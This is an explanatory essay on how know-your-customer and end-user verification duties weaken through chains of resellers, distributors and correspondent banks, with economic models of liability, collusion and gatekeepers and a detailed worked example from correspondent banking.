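# How verification duties weaken through chains of intermediaries and resellers

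## What is a verification duty, and how is it passed down a chain?

A verification duty is a legal or contractual obligation to check who the other party to a transaction is, who will ultimately use the good or service, or what that user will do with it. Banks owe such duties when they open accounts, and exporters owe them when they ship goods with military uses. The US government has proposed them for companies that rent out computing power. These duties fall on the seller because officials cannot watch every sale and the seller already deals with the buyer.

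Often, though, one or more intermediaries stand between the seller and the user, such as distributors, resellers, brokers and banks that act for other banks. Each transaction between two neighbouring parties is a link. A seller can examine its own buyer, but it depends on that buyer for information about anyone further along the chain, and the buyer depends on the next party in turn.

### A chain of five parties

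A chip maker sells AI processors to a server maker, which builds them into machines and sells those to a distributor abroad. The distributor sells them to a data centre operator, which rents them to a tenant that trains AI models. Suppose a government wants to keep this processing capacity ("compute", whether owned or rented) away from certain companies. It then cares about the tenant, which is four links away from the chip maker.

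The chip maker knows the server maker's factories and past orders, and it can judge whether the quantity ordered makes sense. But it has to trust what it is told about where the finished servers go.

The server maker may see only an order, a payment and a delivery address. In guidance for exporters, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) takes up this very situation: a foreign buyer that resells goods refuses, for competitive reasons, to name its customers. The exporter shows due diligence by asking, but nothing guarantees an answer. It then reports the distributor as the "ultimate consignee", meaning the party abroad that actually receives the shipment, and marks it as a reseller. If the distributor has disclosed its customers' country but no names, the exporter adds the country. So an exporter can file complete and correct paperwork that leaves out the end user.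 (Shipments that need an export licence leave less room, because the exporter must report the consignee whom the licence designates.)

The distributor in the example is the "ultimate consignee" on the form even though it is an intermediary in practice, which can confuse newcomers. It isn't an "intermediate consignee" because it buys on its own account. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, reserves that term for agents who see to delivery, such as forwarding companies. The distributor isn't the end user either. The export-control glossary of the University of Arkansas at Little Rock (UALR) defines an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, and it excludes intermediaries.

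One link further down, the distributor can visit the data centre and watch technicians install the racks, but it must trust that the machines will stay there. Moving them later to an unauthorised user or place, or putting them to an unauthorised use, is called diversion. Governments look for diversion through end-use checks, which are visits before or after shipment to confirm that the declared user has the item and uses it as declared.

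Finally, the operator deals with the tenant. It sees an account name, a payment method and the network addresses people log in from. It may not know who is behind the tenant, or whether the tenant rents the capacity out to someone else. The chip maker knows the most about the product and the least about how it is used, while the operator is in roughly the opposite position.

### Knowing a customer and knowing who is behind it

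The standard verification duty at any one link is "know your customer" (KYC), which means identifying the customer, verifying the identity and understanding the customer's business. Banks have the most developed version. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), a set of guidelines for banks and their supervisors, calls for banks to verify identity against reliable, independent documents or data, preferably documents that are hard to forge or obtain illicitly. Under the guidelines, banks should also learn the account's purpose and the usual size of its transactions so that they can later notice unusual activity.

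When the customer is a company, its name may reveal nothing about the people who run it, so banks must look for the beneficial owner. The Basel Committee takes its definition of this term from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf a transaction takes place.

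Most of this work involves tracing who owns the customer, through each layer of ownership, whereas a resale chain runs from the customer to its own customers. A distributor with a respectable owner can still sell to anyone. The words "on whose behalf" cover someone further along the chain if the buyer is a front for that particular person, but they don't cover the customers of a real distributor that holds its own stock. By checking such a distributor thoroughly, the seller learns a lot about the distributor but little about anyone it sells to.

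### Four ways to reach the far end

The most obvious remedy is for the first party to check the end user directly. The server maker could require the operator's name, inspect the building and ask for a list of tenants. It would then have its own evidence, but it would still need the distributor's cooperation to learn whom to check, and it would have to repeat the work whenever the tenants changed.

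Reliance means accepting another party's check in place of one's own, as banks do in correspondent banking. A correspondent bank holds an account for another bank, the respondent, and makes payments on its behalf, so the respondent's customers benefit from an account at a bank that has never met them. FATF (2016) clarified that correspondents must examine the respondent but need not run due diligence on each of its customers. Under FATF's Recommendation 13, as published by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, the correspondent must understand the respondent's business, reputation and supervision, and assess its controls against money laundering. For "payable-through accounts", which the respondent's customers use directly, the correspondent must also satisfy itself that the respondent has checked those customers and can supply the details on request. The correspondent thus examines the respondent's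 checking system and relies on that system to check the customers. It knows even less about the end customers in a nested relationship, where further banks use the respondent's account without the correspondent having taken them on as customers.

An attestation is less demanding than verification. It is a signed statement that a fact is true, given to someone who cannot observe the fact. One example in US export rules is Form BIS-711, which the ultimate consignee and the purchaser sign, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision lets a bank ask for a written declaration of beneficial ownership but warns it not to rely solely on the declaration. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives exporters more freedom. They may rely on a customer's statements, and repeat them in their own official filings, unless something suspicious obliges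 them to verify. A claim from the distributor can therefore enter government records under the exporter's name without anyone having checked it.

With flow-down, the first party binds the next, by contract or under a regulation, to do the check and pass on the same duty. The US Commerce Department proposed a scheme close to this for cloud computing in January 2024. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), US providers and their foreign resellers would both have to run written programmes for identifying foreign customers. Providers would also be responsible for their resellers. They would have to give the department a reseller's programme within ten days of a request, certify the programmes every year, and close, within 30 days, the account of any reseller that broke the rules, unless the reseller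 corrected the violation. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the scheme as proposed and not enacted.

The provider would have to produce the reseller's *programme*, a description of how the reseller identifies people. The provider can have this document without knowing who those people are. Flow-down can therefore revert to reliance, or to attestation, if the provider only collects the document and signs the yearly form.

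Regulators also combine these methods. In a US rule on chip exports to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026), one condition is that a qualified outside laboratory reviews every shipment before it leaves the United States. Another is that the ultimate consignee uses rigorous KYC to prevent unauthorised remote access. This second duty falls to the consignee because a laboratory testing a chip before export can't check who will later use it remotely.

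### The knowledge standard

If a barred company does get the servers, whether anyone up the chain has broken the law often depends on a knowledge standard, a rule that makes a party liable only if it knew, or had strong reason to know, of the violation. In US export rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge to include both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability" that it exists or will occur. Officials may infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under a US rule of November 2026, whether some sales to data centres need a licence also depends on knowledge, specifically what the seller knows about the data centre's customers.

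The high-probability wording is aimed at wilful blindness, the choice not to find out. In *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, compliance practitioners Carlson and Huneke reduce it to a question for the exporter: "What did you really think was happening?" US anti-bribery law has had the same wording since 1988, and prosecutors use it against companies that pay bribes through third-party agents.

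The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters that, without "red flags" or an express requirement in the rules, they have no duty to "go behind" what a customer tells them. A red flag is an abnormal circumstance that suggests a wrong use, user or destination, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers or paperwork that lists a freight forwarder as the final destination. Once a flag appears, the exporter must inquire. If it cannot explain the flag and goes ahead anyway, it risks being found to have had "knowledge". A firm also may not "self-blind", for example by having its sales staff discourage customers from talking about end use. What one employee knows can count as the firm's knowledge.

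This fits a direct sale fairly well. It works less well in a chain, because the duty to inquire arises from information that reaches the firm, and less of it does when an intermediary keeps quiet. The ban on self-blinding stops the server maker from deliberately avoiding information, but it doesn't make the distributor disclose any.

The agency has partly closed this gap by treating uncertainty about the end user as a red flag in itself. It gives the example of an order for chip-making equipment from a distributor that has no factory. The distributor could not be the end user, and the supplier ought to know who is, because it would normally customise or install the equipment. The agency says suppliers would typically also know the end user of advanced computing items. A server maker could therefore complete the Census filing correctly, with "reseller" in the right box, and still have a red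 flag to resolve before it ships. It is less clear how far this applies to standard servers that suppliers routinely sell through distributors, and the agency notes that its guidance does not change the regulations.

How much inquiry is enough is also debatable. The agency asks whether the exporter can explain or justify the red flags. Carlson and Huneke, practitioners who expected tougher enforcement, cautiously advise exporters to go much further than the guidance asks and establish that evasion will not happen. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adding a "reasonable person" test to the definition of knowledge and dropping the phrase "high probability". Such a test would depend on what a sensible exporter would have understood from the facts, even if the actual exporter understood them differently. The current definition still includes "high probability", so the starting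 point remains what the firm itself was aware of. Some export violations carry administrative penalties regardless of knowledge, but the broad prohibition on going ahead with a transaction that one knows to involve a violation is not one of them.

### Three things "degradation" can mean

Saying that a check "degrades" along a chain can mean more than one thing. It may mean that the information gets worse. For example, the operator gives the distributor an honest list of tenants in January, but by June two have left and a third is renting its capacity to a stranger. The list may also lose detail as intermediaries pass it up the chain, from names to a country to the single word "reseller". The chip maker can end up with the wrong picture even if everyone worked hard and told the truth.

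Weakening may also mean that parties put less effort into checking. The operator has the information it needs in the tenant's registration papers, but an employee files them unread. How carefully a party checks depends largely on who pays for the check and who bears the loss when it fails.

Or it may mean that nobody can be held liable. The tenant turns out to belong to a barred company. The chip maker sold to a well-known server maker. The server maker asked the distributor for names and was refused, but saw nothing else wrong. The distributor holds a signed statement from the operator, and the operator checked documents that were good forgeries. Each of them can argue that it met its duty at its own link and did not know about the rest. This can happen even when every party has been careful. By contrast, under the 2024 cloud proposal a provider would remain answerable for its resellers'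 programmes however little it knew about their customers.

Any of the three could put a restricted chip in the wrong building, so finding one there does not show which occurred. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Fresher records help with stale information, audits or surprise tests help with idle staff, and a gap in liability calls for a rule that names who is liable. Such a rule can backfire by making the information worse. A bank that fears being held liable for people it cannot see may resort to de-risking, which means ending whole classes of customer relationships instead of managing the risk of each. FATF opposes the practice, partly because it can make the financial system less transparent.

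### Four chains compared

Chains also differ in what the first party can see after the deal. A server maker learns little about a machine it has sold unless the customer asks for help. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a request to service or upgrade an item as a red flag if the item's licence history is in doubt, or if a third party has altered it for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence. A cloud provider keeps the machine and can continue to monitor its use. The customer data in the 2024 proposal, as listed by Gibson Dunn, include the network addresses from which a customer connects and the date and time of each access.

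AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, also form chains when one agent gives part of its work to another. The person or organisation they act for is the principal, and the sequence from the principal through the agents is a delegation chain. Identity matters in these chains too, but the main thing to verify is authority, meaning whether the principal approved what the last agent is about to do.

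| Chain | Who checks | What they check | What the first party can still observe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | The respondent checks its customers; the correspondent checks the respondent | Identity, beneficial owner and business; the respondent's own controls | Payments through the account it holds, and customer details if the respondent supplies them |
| Goods | Each seller checks its buyer; officials sometimes visit the user | End user, end use and destination | Very little, apart from requests for service or upgrades |
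| Cloud | The provider or reseller that opens the account | Identity, beneficial owner, means of payment and place of use | Logins and activity on its own machines; the people behind a reseller's account only with the reseller's help |
| AI agent | The principal, or the agent that hands over the task | Who authorised the task, and within what limits | Its own instructions and the result; the steps between only if the other agents keep and share records |

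## Why would a check lose force at each link?

More intermediaries could make a chain safer. Suppose four parties examine the same customer before a sale, each independently catches half of the bad customers, and any one of them can stop the deal. A bad customer then gets through only if all four miss it, a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. Intermediaries may also know more than the original seller. A distributor in the customer's city can notice an empty office that a manufacturer on another continent would miss.

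The 94 per cent figure depends on three conditions that resale chains often fail to meet. All four parties must check the same customer, but in the chain from chip maker to tenant, only the data centre operator deals with the tenant. Each party must reach its judgement independently. And a refusal must be final, so that the customer can't try another seller.

### Copied checks

Suppose the first of four parties checks the customer and issues a certificate, and the other three accept it. They miss whatever the first party missed, so the chain catches 50 per cent of bad customers, the same as one check. Partial copying also loses much of the benefit of repeated checks. If each later party copies the earlier result four times out of five and does its own check the fifth time, it misses 90 per cent of the bad customers that reach it. The chain then catches about 64 per cent.

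Checks can lose force even when every party is careful. If half of the bad customers hold forged papers good enough to fool any examiner, four careful parties who all examine the papers can catch at most the other half between them. To catch more, they would need different kinds of evidence, such as a site visit by one party and a review of bank records by another.

Legal research on "gatekeepers", professionals such as lawyers, accountants and investment bankers who can stop a client's fraud, long overlooked this problem. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch criticises earlier writers for assuming that a single gatekeeper acts on each deal, or that each of several could stop the fraud independently. Tuch argues that real gatekeepers depend on one another and that gaps open up when they divide the work, and suggests reforms that would compel them to cooperate. Cooperation should help most if each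 gatekeeper holds different evidence, since sharing copies of the same certificate won't add much.

A certificate can also be worth having even if it is inaccurate. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira criticize public enforcers for going easier on corporate wrongdoers who relied on outside experts. They want enforcers to give this credit only if the experts face a meaningful threat of liability, or at least some transparency. Otherwise a company can buy protection from an expert who has little reason to check carefully.

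### Information lost on the way

Even honest parties who copy nothing may pass on less than they know. If each link preserves 90 per cent of the relevant information, four links preserve about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). The chip maker, four links from the tenant, would then lack about a third of the information, possibly including the tenant's name.

This idea comes from the economist Williamson (1967), who tried to explain in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* why firms don't grow without limit. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. A larger firm needs more layers of managers. If the fraction is *a* at every step, the lowest of *n* layers carries out only *a* to the power *n* − 1 of what the top intended. Information degrades in the same way as it travels up.

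Williamson's evidence was a set of psychological experiments by Frederic Bartlett. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's description of them. Bartlett had people pass descriptions and arguments along by word of mouth. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, yet the participants often believed they had left out nothing important. In another test, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

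The weak point is the 90 per cent figure. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of this literature, points out that Williamson assumes the loss rate without explaining it. The result is very sensitive to that rate: four links preserve 92 per cent of the information if each keeps 98 per cent, but only 41 per cent if each keeps 80 per cent.

A check doesn't have to lose force at each link. Mookherjee describes a 1978 model by Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz in which the firm monitors each layer of supervisors as closely as the supervisors monitor the workers. Everyone then keeps working at the same rate, and the firm can add layers indefinitely. This result fails if people know exactly when they will be watched, but it holds if audits are random. Calvo and Wellisz also assume that supervisors report honestly.

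Some evidence suggests that the loss also depends on what managers are trying to control. *Transmission Control through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires across 215 departments to compare control over results with control over behaviour. Control over results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. If the same holds for chains of firms, a duty to produce a countable result ("show us the serial numbers in the rack") should weaken less along the chain than an instruction to be careful.

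Resale chains also differ from Williamson's firm in other ways. A scanned passport doesn't change each time it is forwarded, as a spoken story does when it is retold, so a chain that passes on original documents may lose very little information. But no one at the top of the chain can order an independent distributor to hand over its customer list. Intermediaries probably leave out much of the lost information deliberately, and Williamson's arithmetic describes that loss without explaining why they do it.

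### Twenty resellers to choose from

An evader can also try several resellers instead of staying in one chain. Suppose 20 resellers offer the same server and each is independently lax with a probability of 10 per cent. The chance that all 20 are strict is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one is lax is about 88 per cent. Although nine in ten resellers do their job on average, the evader needs to find only one that doesn't.

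Making resellers stricter on average helps less than one might expect. If regulators halve the share of lax resellers from 10 to 5 per cent, an evader who tries 20 resellers still has a 64 per cent chance of finding a lax one. At 1 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent. Requiring buyers to pass several independent checks makes a chain safer, but giving them more sellers to choose from, as a market with many distributors does, makes evasion easier.

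The calculation assumes that the evader can freely try every reseller and that each reseller's laxity is independent of the others'. It also assumes that refusals leave no record. If resellers told each other about refusals, the evader might get only one or two tries.

### When does it pay to check?

A reseller partly chooses how lax to be. One that cares only about money will check a buyer if checking costs less than the penalty it expects for not checking. For example, a buyer might have a 5 per cent chance of being a front for a barred company. A check costs 2,000 dollars and, to keep things simple, always exposes a front. The reseller's margin on the sale is 100,000 dollars, so checking also carries an expected loss of 5,000 dollars, which brings its total cost to 7,000 dollars.

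If the reseller skips the check, it sells to a front 5 per cent of the time, and the authorities catch 2 per cent of those sales, so one unchecked sale in a thousand ends in a penalty. A firm that can lose 10 million dollars therefore faces an expected penalty of 10,000 dollars per unchecked sale, and it checks, while a shell company worth 100,000 dollars faces an expected penalty of 100 dollars and skips the check.

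In symbols, the reseller checks if

$$c + b\,m < b\,d\,\min(F, A)$$

where *c* is the price of the check, *b* the chance that the buyer is bad, *m* the margin, *d* the chance that the authorities catch a bad sale, *F* the fine and *A* everything the reseller owns. The smaller of *F* and *A* matters because nobody can pay more than they have.

| Case | Cost of checking (dollars) | Expected penalty, firm with 10 million | Expected penalty, shell with 100,000 | Who checks |
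|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above, with a fine of 10 million | 7,000 | 10,000 | 100 | The firm |
| Fine rises to 100 million | 7,000 | 10,000 | 100 | The firm |
| The check itself is free | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100 | The firm |
| Margin doubles to 200,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 100 | Neither |
| Authorities catch 1 per cent of bad sales | 7,000 | 5,000 | 50 | Neither |
| Authorities catch every bad sale | 7,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 | The firm |

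The shell company doesn't check in any of these cases. Even with perfect enforcement, it expects to lose only 5,000 dollars, provided its owners take out the profit on the sale before the fine arrives. The larger firm does check, but it would stop if the goods became twice as profitable or the authorities became half as watchful. With the original numbers, checking is worthwhile only for a reseller with at least 7 million dollars to lose.

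*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how people and firms behave when they are "judgment-proof", meaning they can't pay in full what a court orders them to pay. Someone with 30,000 dollars treats liability of 100,000 the same as liability of 30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. Shavell shows that under strict liability, where whoever causes harm pays for it regardless of care, injurers with very few assets take no care. Above a certain level of wealth they take some, and they take more as they get richer. Injurers who can't pay in full also take part in risky activities too often.

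The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because an injurer who has taken proper care owes nothing. Suppose the check in the reseller example exposes only half of the fronts, and its total cost falls to 4,500 dollars. Checking saves the larger firm 5,000 dollars under strict liability, by halving its expected penalty, but the full 10,000 under negligence, because a reseller that checked isn't liable even for the fronts it missed. Under negligence, checking therefore saves money for any reseller with more than 4.5 million dollars to lose, compared with 9 million under strict liability.

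Shavell's model is about accidents, and everyone who causes one faces liability. The 2 per cent chance of getting caught is an addition to it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue that writers have wrongly treated escaping detection and being unable to pay as the same thing. The table supports keeping them apart, because better detection changes the larger firm's behaviour and does nothing for the shell. The model also takes the injurer's wealth as fixed, whereas the owners of a reseller can decide how much money to leave in it. (A follow-up by Shavell (2005) models individuals, though Shavell expects many of the conclusions to hold for firms.)

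This choice gives shell companies a commercial advantage. The larger firm, which checks, expects to earn 93,000 dollars per sale after paying for checks and turning away fronts, while the shell expects 99,900. The shell can offer a discount of several thousand dollars and still earn more than the larger firm, so business should move to it.

Governments have ways to respond, and Shavell finds a drawback in each. A minimum-assets rule keeps out small firms that would have been careful. Compulsory liability insurance works if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but if they can't, insured firms may take even less care than before. Another option is to extend liability to a richer party that can control the injurer's conduct. Van Loo writes that US law does this more often than people think, and that large companies must police third parties under environmental, employment and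 consumer protection law, among other fields. A company that outsources a risky sale can still be liable for it.

### Collusion between checker and checked

The shell company doesn't look, but a reseller may look, find something and keep quiet. The standard model of this kind of concealment comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper (Tirole, 1985) later published as a journal article (Tirole, 1986). The model has a principal at the top, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor in between who sees things the principal can't.

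In one of Tirole's examples, the agent is a factory worker and the supervisor is an engineer who samples the worker's output for faulty pieces. If the engineer is honest, the principal can simply pay the engineer a fixed salary, which removes any reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the engineer's reports.

When a worker gains from a favourable report, he can share the gain with the engineer who writes it. If the principal who hired the engineer can't see that side deal, the engineer will underreport faults. In the extreme case, where the principal observes only that the goods arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole notes that side payments are often not money. Defence contractors, for instance, hire officials they used to deal with. Long relationships make such favours easier to enforce, which is one reason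 to use outside consultants or rotate supervisors.

The remedy is to pay the supervisor by results, if the principal can observe any. In the published version, as Mookherjee describes it, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it, so the principal rewards the supervisor for disclosing evidence and reduces what the worker gains from hiding it.

A reseller fits this model imperfectly, and most of the differences weaken the check further. Tirole's principal hires and pays the supervisor, whereas governments generally don't pay resellers to check anyone. The reseller earns its income from the customer it is supposed to examine, so its ordinary margin gives it a reason to stay silent even without a secret bribe. Resellers and their customers can also invent evidence, such as a false end-user statement. They don't need a long relationship either, because the customer pays on delivery.

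Mookherjee also sets out when a principal loses nothing by leaving a task to a middle party. The principal must contract with the middle party before the middle party deals with anyone below it, and must be able to monitor part of what happens below, such as the price the middle party pays its supplier. The middle party must also be indifferent to risk and able to bear large losses. Mookherjee thinks this might apply, if at all, to large, wealthy corporations, for example in defence procurement. A small reseller fails nearly all of these conditions if it approaches the manufacturer with a buyer already lined up, keeps its prices secret and owns almost nothing.

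### Paid not to look

An agent can collude with a supervisor before there is anything to report, by paying the supervisor to stop monitoring. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include this kind of collusion. It finds that the principal can sometimes ignore the possibility, particularly when monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost.

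Under a knowledge standard, a firm may stop checking even if nobody pays it to. The reseller in the earlier example, with 10 million dollars to lose and a check that always works, faced an expected penalty of 10,000 dollars if it skipped the check. Suppose the authorities, having caught a bad sale, must also prove that the reseller was aware of a high probability that the buyer was a front. If they can prove this half the time, the expected penalty falls to 5,000 dollars, less than the 7,000 dollars that checking costs. Checking would pay only if the authorities won at least 70 per cent of the cases against resellers that never asked.

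Asking questions can also create liability for a reseller, because if it discovers a red flag and sells anyway, its own inquiry becomes evidence against it. The US ban on self-blinding is meant to stop firms from avoiding questions for this reason, but it is hard to apply to a firm that did what its competitors do and asked only what the form required.

### Making the gatekeeper liable

Since thin resellers don't respond to penalties, a government might look for someone else in the chain to hold liable. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should impose liability on parties who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and proposals to punish employers who hire immigrants without legal status. Similar questions now arise for online platforms,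 and Spier and Van Loo (2025) list a platform's capacity to prevent harm among the key factors for its liability.

Relying on gatekeepers works only if their refusal stops the misconduct. An auditor's refusal can do so if the law requires an audit and other auditors are equally strict. A reseller's refusal usually can't if the buyer can go to 19 others. A maker of scarce chips is a better gatekeeper because every chain starts with it. It is also rich enough to fear a large fine, but it is further from the user and so knows less about them. The parties with the most information may therefore have the least to lose.

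*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) supports a proposal to extend gatekeeper liability but accepts that such liability is hard to justify. It must deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives when combined with the liability of the wrongdoers themselves, and that depends on many conditions that are difficult to establish.

Greater liability also harms honest customers. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) treats setting the level of liability as a trade-off between the gatekeeper's incentives and the harm to the market it serves. With the earlier numbers, suppose a firm under strict liability can pay any fine and its check exposes half of the fronts. After checking, it still has a 2.5 per cent chance of serving a front. With a 2 per cent chance of getting caught and a fine of 10 million dollars, the expected penalty is 5,000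 dollars per customer, on top of 2,000 for the check. A customer has to bring in a margin of about 7,200 dollars to be worth serving. If the fine doubles, the threshold rises to about 12,300.

The firm will turn away everyone below the threshold, and 19 out of 20 of them are honest. If a proper check protected the firm from liability, the threshold would be only about 2,100 dollars. Heavier liability improves checks up to a point, since the same firm wouldn't have checked at all under a very small fine. Past that point, it mainly reduces the number of customers the firm accepts.

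### Five predictions

1. **Copied checks add little.** If several parties rely on the same certificate or document, the later ones should catch few bad customers that the first one missed. The prediction fails if later parties regularly stop such customers using the same papers.

2. **Evaders move to the weakest link.** When one reseller or country tightens its checks, the trade should reappear through a laxer one. A lasting fall in the total, with no matching rise elsewhere, would count against this.

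3. **Thinly capitalised intermediaries appear where liability falls.** New companies with few assets should turn up at the link that bears the penalty, and more often than in similar trade without such penalties. If established firms with a lot to lose commit just as many violations, limited assets aren't the main explanation.

4. **Knowledge standards reward not asking.** Firms that are liable only for what they knew should ask fewer questions about the end user than similar firms with a positive duty to find out. Field experiments, in which researchers pose as suspicious customers, can measure how much firms ask.

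5. **Heavier liability at the top leads to exit as well as to better checks.** Large firms should examine the customers they keep more closely and drop others altogether, as banks do when they de-risk. The dropped customers should mostly be the ones that bring in little money, whether or not they are the most dangerous. Better checks without any exit would refute the prediction, and so would exit without better checks.

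## How far must a bank know its customers' customers?

Correspondent banking is a good first test of these predictions because regulators have set out in detail which bank must check whom. The correspondent examines only the respondent, but it has to ask about the respondent's customers when a payment looks odd.

### One payment by three routes

Suppose a furniture maker in a small country owes 40,000 dollars to a timber supplier in New York. The furniture maker banks with Harbour Bank, which has no US branch but keeps a dollar account at a large New York bank. Harbour Bank is the respondent and the New York bank is the correspondent. When the furniture maker orders the payment, Harbour Bank takes the money from the furniture maker's account and sends the correspondent a payment message. The correspondent deducts 40,000 dollars from Harbour Bank's dollar account and sends the money to the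 supplier's bank, which credits the supplier.

Only Harbour Bank is the correspondent's customer. The message should also name the payer (the "originator") and the payee (the "beneficiary", which is different from a beneficial owner), and the correspondent can compare both names with a sanctions list. This check will catch a barred company that pays under its own name but not one that uses a front, because the correspondent doesn't know whether the furniture maker has a workshop. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, accepts in its *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking 2022* (2022) that the correspondent "will not be in a position to verify identity" or to understand the transaction fully.

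Now suppose the furniture maker banks with Village Savings, which has no dollar account and sends its dollar payments through Harbour Bank. This is a nested relationship. If Harbour Bank leaves the name of Village Savings out of the payment message, the correspondent can't see it, and the furniture maker can look like Harbour Bank's own customer. The correspondent will then assume that Harbour Bank, which it has examined, checked the furniture maker, when a bank it has never heard of did so. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision nevertheless calls nesting an integral and generally legitimate part of correspondent banking, since it lets regional banks give small local ones access to the international system.

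With a payable-through account, Harbour Bank lets the furniture maker use the New York account directly. According to FATF's *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016), such users can write cheques and make deposits like any other account holder. The correspondent now takes instructions from the furniture maker, but Harbour Bank still holds the identity records.

| Route | Names the correspondent should see | Whom it has examined | Who holds the furniture maker's records |
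|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Harbour Bank, furniture maker, supplier | Harbour Bank | Harbour Bank |
| Nested | The same, plus Village Savings if Harbour Bank includes it | Harbour Bank | Village Savings |
| Payable-through | Harbour Bank, furniture maker as direct user, supplier | Harbour Bank | Harbour Bank, which must supply them on request |

The correspondent can thus see three or four names while having examined only one of the parties.

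### Where the duty stops

Besides the examination of the respondent already described, Recommendation 13, in the text CFATF publishes, requires senior managers to approve each new relationship and the correspondent to understand clearly which bank is responsible for what. The correspondent must refuse to deal with shell banks, which have no physical presence in the country that licensed them and don't belong to a supervised group. It must also satisfy itself that its respondents don't let shell banks use their accounts.

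The shell-bank duty extends past the respondent, Harbour Bank, to its customers. The duty is manageable because Harbour Bank can exclude all shell banks, and the correspondent doesn't need to learn who Harbour Bank's other customers are.

In the mid-2010s, banks were unsure whether they also had to check a respondent bank's individual customers, and the phrase "know your customer's customer" added to the confusion. FATF issued a statement in June 2015 and, after banks asked for more detail, wrote in its 2016 guidance that there was "no expectation, intention or requirement" for such checks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision adds in its 2026 guidelines that correspondents need not duplicate the respondent's customer data. FATF has amended its Recommendations (FATF 2012) many times, most recently in June 2026, but none of the changes it lists up to February 2025 concerns Recommendation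 13.

A stricter rule would be hard to carry out. Large international banks act as correspondents for thousands of others. A correspondent serving 1,000 respondent banks with 100,000 customers each would need files on 100 million people and companies, nearly all of whom another bank has already identified.

The correspondent must still know what kinds of customers Harbour Bank has. Before it opens the account, FATF expects it to learn whom Harbour Bank will serve through the account, whether those customers include other banks, how much money will flow and which parts of its business Harbour Bank considers high-risk. The correspondent may get this information from Harbour Bank but must then verify it. It should also confirm that someone independent audits Harbour Bank's controls. For a riskier respondent, it might read the audit, interview the compliance officers or visit. FATF rules out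 simplified checks when a foreign bank will use the account for its customers' payments.

The correspondent can establish that Harbour Bank has a procedure for finding beneficial owners, but it has to look at actual cases to find out whether staff follow it. The Wolfsberg Group suggests comparing what the respondent said about its controls at the last review with what has happened since. The evidence could include unexplained jumps in volume, suspicious activity reports, payment messages with missing names and poor answers to questions. Much of this evidence comes from the correspondent's own records, so unlike copied certificates, it doesn't depend on what Harbour Bank says about itself.

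### Questions after the money has gone

Suppose Harbour Bank told the correspondent to expect about 2 million dollars a month in payments, mostly from small manufacturers buying materials. In June, a single customer sends 6 million dollars in round sums to a consultancy, and the monitoring system raises an alert. If the correspondent's staff can't explain the payments, they send Harbour Bank a "request for information".

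FATF's examples of what to ask include how long Harbour Bank has had this customer, whether it rates the customer as high-risk, and what the account is for. The correspondent can also ask who the beneficial owners are, where the money came from, how the customer is connected to the recipient, and what goods or services the customer bought. Together, the answers would make up most of a KYC file on this one customer. FATF nevertheless insists that asking these questions doesn't amount to due diligence on the respondent's customer. The distinction makes some sense, because an alert triggers the questions, much as a red flag does for an exporter, so the correspondent asks about a few customers instead of all of them.

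In practice, according to FATF, the correspondent follows up after the transaction is complete, so for most unusual payments its questions come too late to stop the payment. Correspondents can monitor riskier accounts in real time, and sanctions screening works differently because banks have to freeze a listed party's money. The earlier calculation, in which four checkers caught 94 per cent of bad customers, assumed that any of them could stop the deal, but a correspondent that asks afterwards can only make the next payment harder.

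The correspondent does have some leverage over the next payment. If Harbour Bank answers late or vaguely, the correspondent may report the transaction to the authorities as suspicious and reassess the whole relationship. FATF also wants the correspondent to consider past failures to answer when deciding how closely to monitor. Harbour Bank needs its dollar account every day, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. A server maker that has already shipped its machines and been paid has no comparable leverage over a distributor. This is probably the main reason to expect checks to weaken less in banking than in the resale of goods.

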